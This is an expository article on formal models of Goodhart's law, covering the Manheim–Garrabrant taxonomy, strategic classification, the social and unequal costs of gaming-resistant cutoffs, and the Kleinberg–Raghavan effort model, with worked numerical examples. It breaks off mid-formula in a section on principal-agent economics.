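# Strategic classification and the Kleinberg–Raghavan effort model as formal versions of Goodhart's law

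## Goodhart's law and the four kinds of failure named in 2018

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone rewards people for scoring well on it. It applies wherever an evaluator cannot directly observe what they care about (the goal) and uses a number instead (the proxy, or metric). For decades the law was little more than a saying. Since 2016 computer scientists have built game-theoretic models of how people respond to such numbers, chiefly strategic classification and the Kleinberg–Raghavan effort model. Separately, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorted the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds.

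A clear case is a school experiment that began in Texarkana, Arkansas, in 1969, in which private contractors taught reading and mathematics to pupils who were behind, under a money-back guarantee. Wilms and Chapleau (1999), in *The Illusion of Paying Teachers For Student Performance*, an opinion piece against performance pay, report that after the first 48 hours of instruction the average pupil had gained more than two grade levels in reading and one in mathematics. Then it came out that a contractor had been teaching to the test. The psychologist Donald Campbell adds in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gain in test score, and that they had taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. They replied that raising scores on that test was the goal everyone had agreed to. In this case the pupils' learning was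 the goal, the score was the proxy, and the contractors were the agents, meaning the people whom the rule judges and who respond to it.

Goodhart's own case came from the Bank of England, where around 1970 he helped to estimate how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct limits on lending, since interest rates could apparently replace them. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred. Much the same happened in other developed countries. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a footnote for a 1975 conference in Australia, he joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend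 to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His 1997 wording drops "tend to" and names a government as the party that relies on the regularity. The version most people know, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not his. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits it to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Campbell's law is similar to Goodhart's and arguably older, since Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974. It holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will corrupt the process it is meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples, taken from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, shows both effects. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act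 could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which, Skolnick believed, he had never committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate but made the outcomes less just. Campbell's law is about people with something to gain, whereas Goodhart's wording mentions only a regularity and someone putting pressure on it. This difference reappears in the 2018 classification.

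### Selecting states and intervening on them

Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a system that can be in any of a set of states $s$. Each state is assigned two real numbers. The goal $G(s)$ is the state's true value to the evaluator (their word is "regulator"), and the metric $M(s)$ is its score. The evaluator knows too little about $G$ to act on it, and so picks a threshold $c$ and keeps only the states with $M(s) \ge c$. A college that admits every applicant above a certain test score does roughly this. The states are applicants, $M$ is the test score, and $G$ is how much the applicant has learned. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising on $M$ makes the statistical relationship between $M$ and $G$ collapse.

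So far the college only selects, which means it changes whom it admits but leaves the applicants as they are. If it started coaching applicants for the test, it would be intervening, which means changing part of the process that produces the scores. The college learned what a high score means from applicants it had not coached. That knowledge can be good for choosing among uncoached applicants and still be little help in predicting what coaching will do.

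Two of the four kinds can arise from selection alone. In regressional Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2)$, so the states with the highest scores tend to have above-average noise as well as a high $G$. If the noise is unbiased, their $G$ is predictably lower than their $M$. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the relationship the evaluator observed no longer holds. This happens either because the evaluator's model was a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases or because a different process governs the extremes. Height predicts basketball ability among ordinary players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

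### Causal Goodhart

The third kind requires an intervention, which Manheim and Garrabrant define as the evaluator's own. Their example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, so if the planner builds enough of them in one place, the site loses the wind speeds that justified choosing it. The building itself breaks the relationship, which can happen even if the model is entirely correct and the planner has no uncertainty and understands how wind speed relates to power.

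*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates causal Goodhart with someone who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Unlike the planner, whose first few windmills work fine, the umbrella carrier has the causation backwards and fails from the first attempt. Manheim and Garrabrant's text allows for both failures, because it lists lack of foresight and mistaken beliefs about causes among the reasons for causal Goodhart.

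They distinguish three forms by the place where the evaluator intervenes.

The first is intervention on a shared cause. Some factor $X$ drives both the metric and the goal, and the evaluator sets $X$ as high as possible. Suppose $M$ and $G$ each equal $X$ plus an independent error, and $X$ and the two errors all have variance 1. Before the intervention, $M$ and $G$ have a correlation of 0.5. Once the evaluator has fixed $X$, only the errors vary, so the correlation is zero. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skill, which helps them on two tests whose scores are correlated. That skill no longer distinguishes the pupils as it did, so any remaining correlation between the scores comes from other factors and is probably weaker.

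The outcome here need not be bad. In the arithmetic above, the goal rose because $X$ rose. But the evaluator can no longer use the metric, because selecting the best scorers after the intervention means selecting on error. This is why Manheim and Garrabrant warn that a more extreme intervention can do less good than a moderate one, and that further optimisation on the same metric can do harm.

In the second form, the goal causes an intermediary $X$, which causes the metric, and the evaluator sets $X$. The 2018 paper gives no example, but coursework can serve as one. If learning produces good coursework, which produces good grades, a school that hands every pupil a model essay to submit will raise grades without changing learning, and the grades will no longer carry any information about learning.

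The third form is metric manipulation, where the evaluator sets $M$ directly and changes nothing else, as when a teacher changes the grades in the register. The earlier connection between learning and grades makes no difference, because the new grades do not come from that process. If the teacher changes only some of the grades, the register keeps some of its value.

All three failures can happen without a second party who wants something different or even knows that a metric exists. The evaluator's own action breaks the link between the metric and the goal.

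An evaluator can also misread the causal structure but only select on the metric, in which case the failure is regressional or extremal. One such misreading, which Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, matters for the fourth kind of failure. The metric depends on both the goal $G$ and another variable $X$, as in $M \sim \text{normal}(X + G, \sigma_m^2)$, but the evaluator overlooks $X$. Selecting high scores then brings in states where $X$ happens to be high. The resulting failure is regressional as long as nobody deliberately manipulates $X$.

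### Adversarial Goodhart

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goal differs from the evaluator's causes the relationship between the measure and the evaluator's goal to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the evaluator has offered the agent an incentive.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" uses the term adversarial misalignment for cases where there is no incentive. The agent has its own goal, knows which metric the evaluator will select on, and applies its own selection first. The formal version, named after Campbell's law, has two metrics. The evaluator uses $M_R = G_R + X$, its goal plus an extra factor. The agent sees this and chooses $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, its own goal multiplied by the same factor.

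A small case shows how the multiplication works. Let $G_A$ and $X$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally common. The agent keeps only the states where $M_A = 1$, which are those where $G_A$ and $X$ are both $+1$ or both $-1$. This alone gains the agent nothing, because its goal is high in half of these states and low in the other half. The evaluator then selects for high $M_R$, which favours states where $X = +1$. Among the states the agent kept, those are exactly the ones where $G_A = +1$. The agent makes the evaluator's selection serve its goal by restricting the options beforehand, without changing the evaluator's metric or needing much power over the final choice.

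Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point in terms of correlation. $G_A$ and $M_A$ are uncorrelated over the full set of states but positively correlated on the states that the evaluator selects. Manheim and Garrabrant state this for any normally distributed $X$ with mean $\mu$, which is slightly too general. If $G_A$ and $X$ are independent, the covariance of $G_A$ and $M_A$ is $\mu$ times the variance of $G_A$, so it is zero only when $\mu = 0$. The argument works in that case, because the evaluator's selection raises the average of $X$ above zero. The evaluator is also worse off. When $X$ can take large and small values, the agent's filter favours those that are large in either direction, which are noise to the evaluator. The scores that pass the threshold then depend more on $X$ and less on $G_R$.

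Campbell's name is an awkward fit for this case, because in his examples the evaluator had given the agents a reason to care about the metric. The Texarkana contractors' pay depended on the scores, and the police departments were under pressure over their clearance rates. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the originators of the older terms discussed, since none of them had defined the terms formally.

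Campbell's examples fit better under the other branch, the cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as only supposedly historical. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. In the normal cobra effect the evaluator changes what the agent wants:

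$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

Here $G_{A_0}$ is the agent's goal before the incentive and $G_{A_R}$ is its goal afterwards. The agent still wants everything it wanted before, but now it also wants the metric to be high. The incentive hasn't made it care about $G_R$, the goal the metric was supposed to stand for. So it looks for a cause of the metric that the evaluator ignored, $Y$, and raises that. This is the same ignored additional cause as before, except that an agent now deliberately raises it. In the cobra story, $Y$ is cobra farming, which the authorities could reasonably ignore while dead cobras were worth nothing.

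The cobra effect also has a non-causal form, with the same formula for the agent's new goal. The agent only selects, without changing any causes, which produces regressional or extremal failure. Campbell mentions a rumoured trick in remedial teaching that fits this pattern, in which a programme that must show gains admits only the pupils who scored lowest on the first test. Some of them just had a bad day and will score higher next time regardless of the teaching.

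### Where the categories overlap

Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect "a form of causal Goodhart using metric manipulation" and note that an agent can also produce a cobra effect through a shared cause or an intermediary. Yet they introduced causal Goodhart as a collapse caused by the evaluator's action. These statements are consistent only if "causal" sometimes refers to a mechanism (someone intervened and broke the link) and sometimes to the evaluator as the person who intervened. The regressional, extremal and causal categories describe how the link broke, while "adversarial" describes who broke it and why.

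According to a footnote, the example of a teacher who changes grades counts as causal Goodhart on the assumption that the teacher is the regulator, and a teacher who is an agent makes "a different case". The act and its effect on the register are the same in both cases. A teacher who sets grades for their own purposes and then tampers with them has committed causal Goodhart. When the Georgia Bureau of Investigation reported in 2011 that educators in Atlanta had corrected pupils' answers on a state test, the teachers were agents, so the same kind of tampering was adversarial.

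*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum critique, objects that the adversarial category is very broad and is defined in terms of agents, while the other three are statistical. It also questions whether regressional Goodhart belongs under the law, since a proxy that was imperfect from the start has not become worse. Manheim replied that the paper had acknowledged that adversarial Goodhart was the least clear of the four. He added, drawing on his later work, that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, adversarial Goodhart overlaps with the other three categories because it is not a separate mechanism.

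Garrabrant proposed the four names shortly before the paper, in a forum post called "Goodhart Taxonomy". The paper's reference list and the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, both date the post to 30 December 2017. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked, repeats the short definitions. Its adversarial definition is simpler than the paper's: optimising for a proxy gives adversaries a reason to correlate their own goal with that proxy, which destroys the proxy's correlation with your goal. This definition is modelled with a single agent whose goal $W$ competes with the evaluator's goal for the same resources, and the example is aspiring basketball professionals who lie about their height.

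The short definition applies whether or not the evaluator offered a reward, because using the proxy is enough to create an incentive. The lying player is harder to classify under the paper's scheme. He may be pursuing an ambition he always had, which would make this misalignment, or the place on the team may count as a reward for measured height, which would make it a cobra effect by metric manipulation. The short definition is also closer to ordinary usage, since Demski and Garrabrant observe that people who cite Goodhart most often mean the adversarial kind.

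*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a later attempt at a general formalisation, credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating the cases "while not fully formalising the problem". That seems fair for the adversarial kind. The formula $G_{A_0} + M_R$ represents the agent's goal once the reward is in place, but it leaves out which actions the agent can take and how much money or effort each requires. Without that information, nobody can work out whether a bounty will lead people to hunt cobras or breed them. Strategic classification and the Kleinberg–Raghavan model supply it.

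## 2016: a classifier that expects to be gamed

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the example of a school that wants to admit promising pupils. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the school could count the books in each applicant's home. The count would be useful until parents heard about it and bought books nobody would read. The paper, published in 2016, gave a name to the study of classifiers whose subjects respond to them.

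A classifier is a rule that accepts or rejects an agent based on features such as the number of books at home. Machine learning builds such rules from past examples, assuming that future cases will resemble them. Evaluators often keep their classifiers secret to preserve that resemblance. Hardt and colleagues object that secrets leak, that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and that regulators sometimes insist on disclosure. They ask how well an evaluator can do with a rule that everybody knows.

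### The game

The evaluator (Jury, in the paper) faces an agent (Contestant) whose features $x$ come from a known population. A true classifier $h$ gives each $x$ the label $+1$ for qualified or $-1$ for unqualified. Changing features from $x$ to $y$ costs the agent $c(x, y)$, and both players know this cost function.

The evaluator moves first and publishes a classifier $f$. The agent sees $f$ and changes $x$ to $\Delta(x)$, which may be $x$ itself. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower responds to it. The payoffs are

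$$\text{evaluator: } \Pr[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))] \qquad \text{agent: } f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))$$

The evaluator wants the decision on the altered features to match the true label of the original ones, because altering the features doesn't change the true label. For example, a family that buys a thousand books still has the same child.

Rejection is worth $-1$ to the agent and acceptance $+1$, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains the agent 2. If $f$ already accepts the agent, the best response is to change nothing. Otherwise, the agent finds the feature list accepted by $f$ that has the lowest cost to reach, and moves there if that cost is below 2. An evaluator who knows $c$ can work out these responses for every possible rule before publishing one. Hardt and colleagues call the best accuracy achievable this way the strategic maximum.

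Early spam-filter models were zero-sum, which does not fit college admissions, where a good student and the college both want the student admitted. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) already used a Stackelberg game, but with squared-distance costs and an equilibrium defined on the training sample.

### Moving the cutoff

Suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, applicants with a true score of 5 or more are qualified, and each applicant is willing to inflate their score by up to 2 points to get in. If the evaluator publishes a cutoff of 5, everyone above 3 can reach it. The evaluator then accepts the unqualified applicants between 3 and 5, who are a fifth of the total.

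With a published cutoff of 7, only people above 5 find it worthwhile to get in, so the errors disappear, but the gaming continues. At a cutoff of 5, the fifth of applicants between 3 and 5 spend an average of 1 each on gaming. At a cutoff of 7, the fifth between 5 and 7 spend the same amount, so the total is unchanged but now falls on qualified people.

This remedy works only if the scale extends high enough. If a point cost only 0.2 and scores still stopped at 10, everyone who started above 0 could reach a perfect score for less than acceptance is worth to them. The evaluator could then do no better than accepting or rejecting everyone, and would be wrong half the time.

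### Finding the cutoff from examples

Real applicants have many features, some cheaper to change than others. Hardt and colleagues can still reduce the problem to a single cutoff when the cost function is separable, meaning that it has the form

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

Here $c_2(y)$ is the price of the features the agent wants to show, and $c_1(x)$ is the amount subtracted for the features the agent already has. A family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays only for the additional 50. Taking the maximum with zero means that switching to cheaper features costs nothing.

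For any classifier $f$, let $s$ be the lowest value of $c_2$ among the feature lists it accepts. An agent at $x$ can be accepted exactly when $s - c_1(x) < 2$, so $s$ alone determines who can get in. The evaluator therefore loses nothing by replacing $f$ with the rule "accept if $c_2(y) \ge s$". When the cost function is linear, this rule weights each feature by how hard it is to fake, regardless of how well it predicts, so a highly predictive feature that anyone can change without effort gets no weight.

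Algorithm 1 in the paper finds $s$ from labelled examples. Each example supplies one candidate cutoff, the highest value of $c_2$ that an agent with those features would be willing to move to. A cutoff that rejects everyone is also a candidate. For each candidate, the algorithm computes whom the rule would admit after agents best respond and counts the mismatches with the true labels. It keeps the candidate with the fewest. In the score example, if the lowest-scoring qualified applicant in the sample has 5.1 and the highest-scoring unqualified one has 4.9, the algorithm picks 7.1. This wrongly rejects the 1% of applicants who score between 5 and 5.1, an error that a larger sample would shrink.

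With enough examples, the result is very likely to be within any chosen margin of the strategic maximum. This is true even when $h$ is computationally hard to learn, because the evaluator only has to choose one cutoff. But the strategic maximum can be low, as it is when points cost 0.2.

The problem is harder when the cost function is a general metric, meaning that a move costs the same in both directions and no detour reduces the cost. Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the strategic maximum is then NP-hard, even if every true label is known, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. In the proof, every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and agents will make only the moves that cost 1.5. Accepting one feature list therefore lets in everyone within reach of it, qualified or not. Choosing the best set to accept is as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem about satisfying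 many logical conditions at once. The proof covers margins that shrink as the population grows, so it does not rule out an efficient algorithm that gets within a fixed margin, such as five percentage points. A second algorithm handles costs that are the minimum of several separable functions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of functions.

### A test on simulated spammers

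Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. The agent here is a spammer who wants the filter to let a review through.

The researchers kept 15 of the 60 available features and set the costs by hand. They assigned high costs to gaining followers and to removing a web address or phone number, without which the spam loses its purpose. Adding words cost a tenth as much. They describe the exact values as "rather arbitrary". They compared their classifier with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that does not account for gaming.

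The researchers simulated spammers' responses to both classifiers instead of observing real ones. To make the test less favourable to their method, they trained it on costs that differed from the ones the simulated spammers faced, and they varied how far the spammers would go. They plot the results as curves without listing accuracies. They report that the new classifier beats the SVM with even a small amount of gaming and despite large errors in the assumed costs. A hybrid that treats the SVM's score as one more costly feature does better still over a range of settings. In its extreme form, this hybrid is the SVM with a shifted cutoff.

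The experiment is good evidence that the method still works when its assumptions about costs are wrong. But every simulated spammer calculated a perfect best response, so the experiment can't show whether real spammers do.

### The model as a cobra effect

The agent's payoff has the form that Manheim and Garrabrant later gave the cobra effect, $G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$. Before there is a rule, the agent only wants to avoid expense, so $G_{A_0}$ is $-c$. Publishing the rule adds $f$, which corresponds to $M_R$. Buying books is the ignored cause $Y$. One difference is that the agent wants a favourable decision, not the highest possible score, so it stops at the cutoff.

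Of the taxonomy's causal forms, every move in this game is metric manipulation, because $h$ applies to the original $x$, which the agent cannot change. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, a survey of the field, notes that under this assumption every adaptation counts as gaming. The model therefore does not distinguish an applicant who studies for the test from one who buys the answers, while Kleinberg and Raghavan's effort model does.

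Unlike the colonial authorities in the cobra story, who overlooked breeding, Jury knows the cost of every change to a score. If that cost is the same for everyone and the scale extends high enough, Jury can offset the gaming by raising the cutoff, so the proxy need not collapse. With a cutoff of 7, however, everyone whose true score is between 5 and 7 shows exactly 7, so Jury can still tell who is qualified but can no longer rank those people.

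In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), the latter being the law's namesake, apply the same idea to regression, where the evaluator predicts a number. They remove the "Goodhart bias" by lowering the intercept when manipulation costs depend on the absolute size of the change, and the slopes when costs depend on its percentage size. Agents still manipulate their data at a cost to themselves, even though they gain nothing from it.

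### Who pays for the accuracy

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this waste from the side of the people being judged. Its "social burden" is the average cost of getting accepted across all qualified people, including those for whom the cost is zero. In the score example, the burden is 0 at a cutoff of 5 and 0.4 at a cutoff of 7, where two fifths of qualified people face an average cost of 1.

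They prove that the conflict is general when looking more likely to succeed takes money or effort and looking less likely takes neither. Any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary cutoff also imposes a higher burden. Hardt and colleagues' solution is the most accurate of these rules and also the most burdensome one worth considering.

Milli and colleagues propose choosing a cutoff in between. In the example, a cutoff of 6 would halve the error, to 10%, while imposing a burden of only 0.1. Removing the remaining error would add three times as much burden. They suggest such a compromise for an aid agency after a disaster, which must limit false claims without making victims struggle to prove their need.

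The burden also falls unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cutoff to deter gaming therefore widens the gap between how much effort the two groups need to qualify. The difference in scores comes from the data, but the researchers assumed how much effort it takes to raise a score and did not observe anyone doing it.

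*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies groups whose members face different costs, such as applicants who can and cannot easily pay for test preparation. Suppose half the applicants in the score example belong to group A and pay 1 per point, and the other half belong to group B and pay 2. The two groups have the same distribution of true scores. A cutoff of 7 is perfect for A but rejects the qualified members of B between 5 and 6. A cutoff of 6 is perfect for B but admits the unqualified members of A between 4 and 5. A cutoff between 6 and 7 makes some of both errors. No sensible cutoff admits unqualified members of B or rejects qualified members of A.

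Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern occurs with general cost functions when there is one feature, and with linear cost functions when there are several. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal accuracy does not hold in this setting, because the evaluator must publish one rule for everyone and cannot tell how large a given applicant's cost was.

Hu and colleagues find cases where subsidising group B leaves both groups worse off, and the example can produce one. Say the evaluator minds rejecting qualified people slightly more than admitting unqualified ones, and so sets the cutoff at 6. A subsidy then halves B's costs, which makes the groups identical. The evaluator moves the cutoff to 7 and makes no errors, but no one else gains. Members of A between 4 and 5 lose their places, and members of both groups between 5 and 7 pay more than before, even with B's subsidy. For example,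 a member of B at 5.5 used to pay 1 and now pays 1.5.

### People who do not respond perfectly

Hardt and colleagues assume that agents know the rule and respond to it exactly. If so, a cutoff of 7 should leave no scores between 5 and 7 and a crowd at 7. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt looked for this pattern in published data and mostly did not find it. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 is smooth around 620, a common cutoff for the best loans. Yelp restaurant ratings show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, although restaurants have a motive to post fake reviews.

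A smooth curve could also mean that few people were gaming, so these cases alone do not show how gamers behave. A field experiment in Kenya by Björkegren and colleagues, which Jagadeesan and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. Participants earned a reward if an app guessed that they had a high income. Those who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who did not see it often moved in the wrong direction.

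The predicted jump appeared in New York's high school exit exams, where teachers raised scores to just above the pass mark while grading. It disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The teachers fit the model because they knew the cutoff and could set the scores themselves, whereas their pupils could only try to score higher.

Small departures from perfect response also destabilize a classifier that the evaluator keeps retraining on new data. If everyone games, a cutoff of 7 in the score example is stable, because the evaluator sees no errors to correct. But if a few people never adjust their scores, they are the only ones between 5 and 7, and all of them are qualified, so the retrained classifier drops the cutoff to 5. The people between 3 and 5 then start gaming again, and the evaluator has to raise the cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a one-feature setting any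 such share of non-gamers, however small, leaves no stable cutoff, so retraining makes the cutoff swing back and forth.

They also show that assuming perfect response leads to the highest cutoff, and so the greatest burden, within a broad class of models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth. They propose instead that each agent responds to a version of the rule that is off by a small random error. In this model the agents bunched at the cutoff spread out, stable rules exist again, and the best cutoff is lower.

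### Publishing the rule or hiding it

Hiding a rule to prevent gaming doesn't stop people from guessing it, though Hardt and colleagues allowed that secrecy might sometimes be necessary. Suppose the cutoff has been 5 for years and the evaluator secretly raises it to 7. Applicants between 3 and 5 game their way to 5 and still fail. Those between 5 and 7 are qualified, but they see no reason to do anything and fail too. The error returns to 20%, whereas announcing the new cutoff would have removed it.

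Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse a general version in which agents arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules. A number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 describes how long they remember old rules. In some settings, hiding the rule instead of publishing it multiplies the evaluator's worst-case number of mistakes by $1/(1-\gamma)$, or ten when $\gamma$ is 0.9. In others, the factor is the largest number of different starting points that agents can disguise as the same feature list. These bounds assume the least favourable sequence of agents and an evaluator who does not randomise, so hiding the rule might cause an ordinary college far fewer extra mistakes. Podimata's survey describes other work on the "price of opacity", the difference in error between a hidden rule and a published one, which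 can be positive or negative.

The evaluator can also publish part of the rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), the evaluator announces a set of possible rules that must include the real one. Their example is a firm that says its coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms, but doesn't say which. A candidate who is good at only one must prepare for both to be safe, and may decide that is too much work, while a candidate who is good at both doesn't need to do anything.

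The best set generally contains more than the single true rule but fewer than all possible rules. The right amount of ambiguity can even make a simple classifier more accurate than it would be if nobody gamed, because it affects who finds it worthwhile to change their features. Adding rules to a given set never makes it easier for qualified people to be accepted, and it can make it harder. Hikri and Rosenfeld tested the approach with simulated users who all prepare for the worst rule in the set, whereas a candidate willing to gamble on the interview topic would behave differently.

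## 2018 to 2019: rewarding honest effort instead of gaming

Hardt and colleagues' game treats every response to the rule as gaming, but one reason to set a test is to make students study. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) built a model in which the evaluator wants only some responses to the rule. They quote Daniel Koretz, who writes on educational testing and lists seven ways teachers prepare students for a test: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want only the first three. A rule whose result nobody could influence would end cheating, but it would also give nobody a reason to work harder.

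### Hidden effort, visible features

In the model, an agent divides a budget $B$ of effort among several actions, putting an amount $x_j$ into action $j$. The list of these amounts is the agent's effort profile. The evaluator cannot see it and observes only features:

$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\, x_j\Big)$$

One unit of effort on action $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ji}$ to feature $i$. Each $f_i$ is an increasing function whose returns may diminish but never grow. The evaluator turns the features into a score, and the agent cares only about that score.

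Kleinberg and Raghavan allow any monotone rule, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the score and there is always at least one feature whose increase raises it. The agent therefore uses the whole effort budget. The evaluator tries to make a chosen effort profile the agent's best response, whereas Jury tried to label people correctly.

Their main example is a class with a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both scores, or cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose every $f_i$ is linear. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework score. If only the test counted, the student would cheat. But if the test and homework each make up half the grade, the student studies, because an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour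 of cheating or copying adds only 1.5.

With a weight $w$ on the test and $1-w$ on homework, studying is worth 2 whatever $w$ is, cheating is worth $3w$, and copying is worth $3(1-w)$, so studying is optimal for any $w$ from 1/3 to 2/3. The same reasoning applies to a review site that ranks restaurants by both ratings and visits. An owner can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both ratings and visits.

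Now suppose an hour of gaming adds 5 points. A student who planned to study for an hour can instead cheat for 24 minutes and copy for 24 minutes, gain the same 2 points on each score, and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise them further, so no choice of weights makes studying optimal. Grading on the lower of the two scores doesn't help, because half an hour of each kind of gaming brings both up to 2.5.

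### Substitutability and the main theorem

Kleinberg and Raghavan call the quantity behind this example substitutability. For a single wanted action $j$, it is the least effort, on any mix of actions, that does at least as much for every feature as one unit of $j$:

$$\kappa_j = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\, y_k \ge \alpha_{ji} \ \text{ for every feature } i$$

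This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Its value is at most 1, because a unit of $j$ can always replace itself. For studying, $\kappa$ is 1 when gaming adds 3 points and 0.8 (the 48 minutes in the example) when gaming adds 5.

If the evaluator wants several actions at once, the agent can swap out any combination of them, so $\kappa$ is the least effort that replaces one unit of the most replaceable combination. Suppose a teacher wants pupils to study both algebra and geometry. An hour of either adds 3 points to its own test, while an hour of learning test-taking tricks adds 2 points to both tests. The teacher can get pupils to study algebra alone by putting most of the weight on the algebra test. To make them study both, the teacher has to weight the tests equally, and then an hour of tricks earns 2 points against 1.5 for studying. Half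 an hour of each subject adds 1.5 points to each test, and 45 minutes of tricks does the same, so $\kappa$ for the pair is 0.75. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use these numbers in a proof but print 2/3, a slip that does not affect the result.)

Their main result, Theorem 3, is that if any monotone rule can induce an effort profile, then so can a linear rule, which is a weighted sum of the features with no negative weights. Linear rules can then also induce any other division of the budget among some or all of the same actions. An efficient algorithm finds suitable weights or shows that none exist. Whether suitable weights exist depends only on the $\alpha_{ji}$, but their values also depend on the budget and the functions $f_i$. For instance, if a student who studies full time is so near the top score that extra effort raises the test score only half as fast, the range of suitable test weights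 moves from 1/3–2/3 to 1/2–4/5.

One half of the proof uses the swap from the example. If $\kappa < 1$, the agent can replace the wanted effort profile with one that takes less total effort and keeps every feature at least as high. Under a monotone rule, the agent can always use the leftover effort to raise its score, so the wanted profile was not optimal.

The other half of the proof must show that suitable weights exist whenever $\kappa = 1$. Kleinberg and Raghavan scale the weights so that no action earns more than 1 point per unit of effort, then maximize what the wanted action earns. This linear program is the dual of the one that defines $\kappa$, so the two have the same optimal value. If $\kappa = 1$, some set of weights therefore lets the wanted action earn the full 1 point, and no alternative earns more. In the classroom with gaming worth 3, a weight of 1/4 on each score achieves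 this. With gaming worth 5, no weight can exceed 1/5, so studying earns at most 4/5, which equals $\kappa$. Because marginal returns to effort never increase, if an agent can't gain by moving a small amount of effort to other actions, moving more won't help either.

Kleinberg and Raghavan use "induce" in a weak sense, requiring only that the wanted profile be one of the agent's best responses. If gaming adds exactly 4 points, $\kappa$ is still 1 and equal weights satisfy the theorem, but an hour of studying and an hour of cheating both add 2 points to the grade, so cheating all term is also a best response. When gaming adds 3, the teacher can avoid such ties by choosing weights strictly inside the range.

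An evaluator may want the best profile that a rule can induce, rather than a particular one. Finding it is easy if the wanted actions can all be induced together or if there are only a few of them, but it is NP-hard in general. Suppose there are many school subjects, and some pairs share test-taking tricks, as algebra and geometry do. The teacher can reward two subjects together only if they share no tricks, so finding the largest set of subjects that pupils can be made to study amounts to the maximum independent set problem, a standard hard problem about networks. Adjusting a rule that already works is also risky. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct two sets of weights that each induce only wanted actions but whose average induces an unwanted one.

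### What economists already knew

Economists had studied this tension for decades as the principal-agent problem, in which an employer pays a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed workers with several tasks, and one of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but the teacher is also supposed to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss. The best bonus for basic skills is then proportional to

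$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

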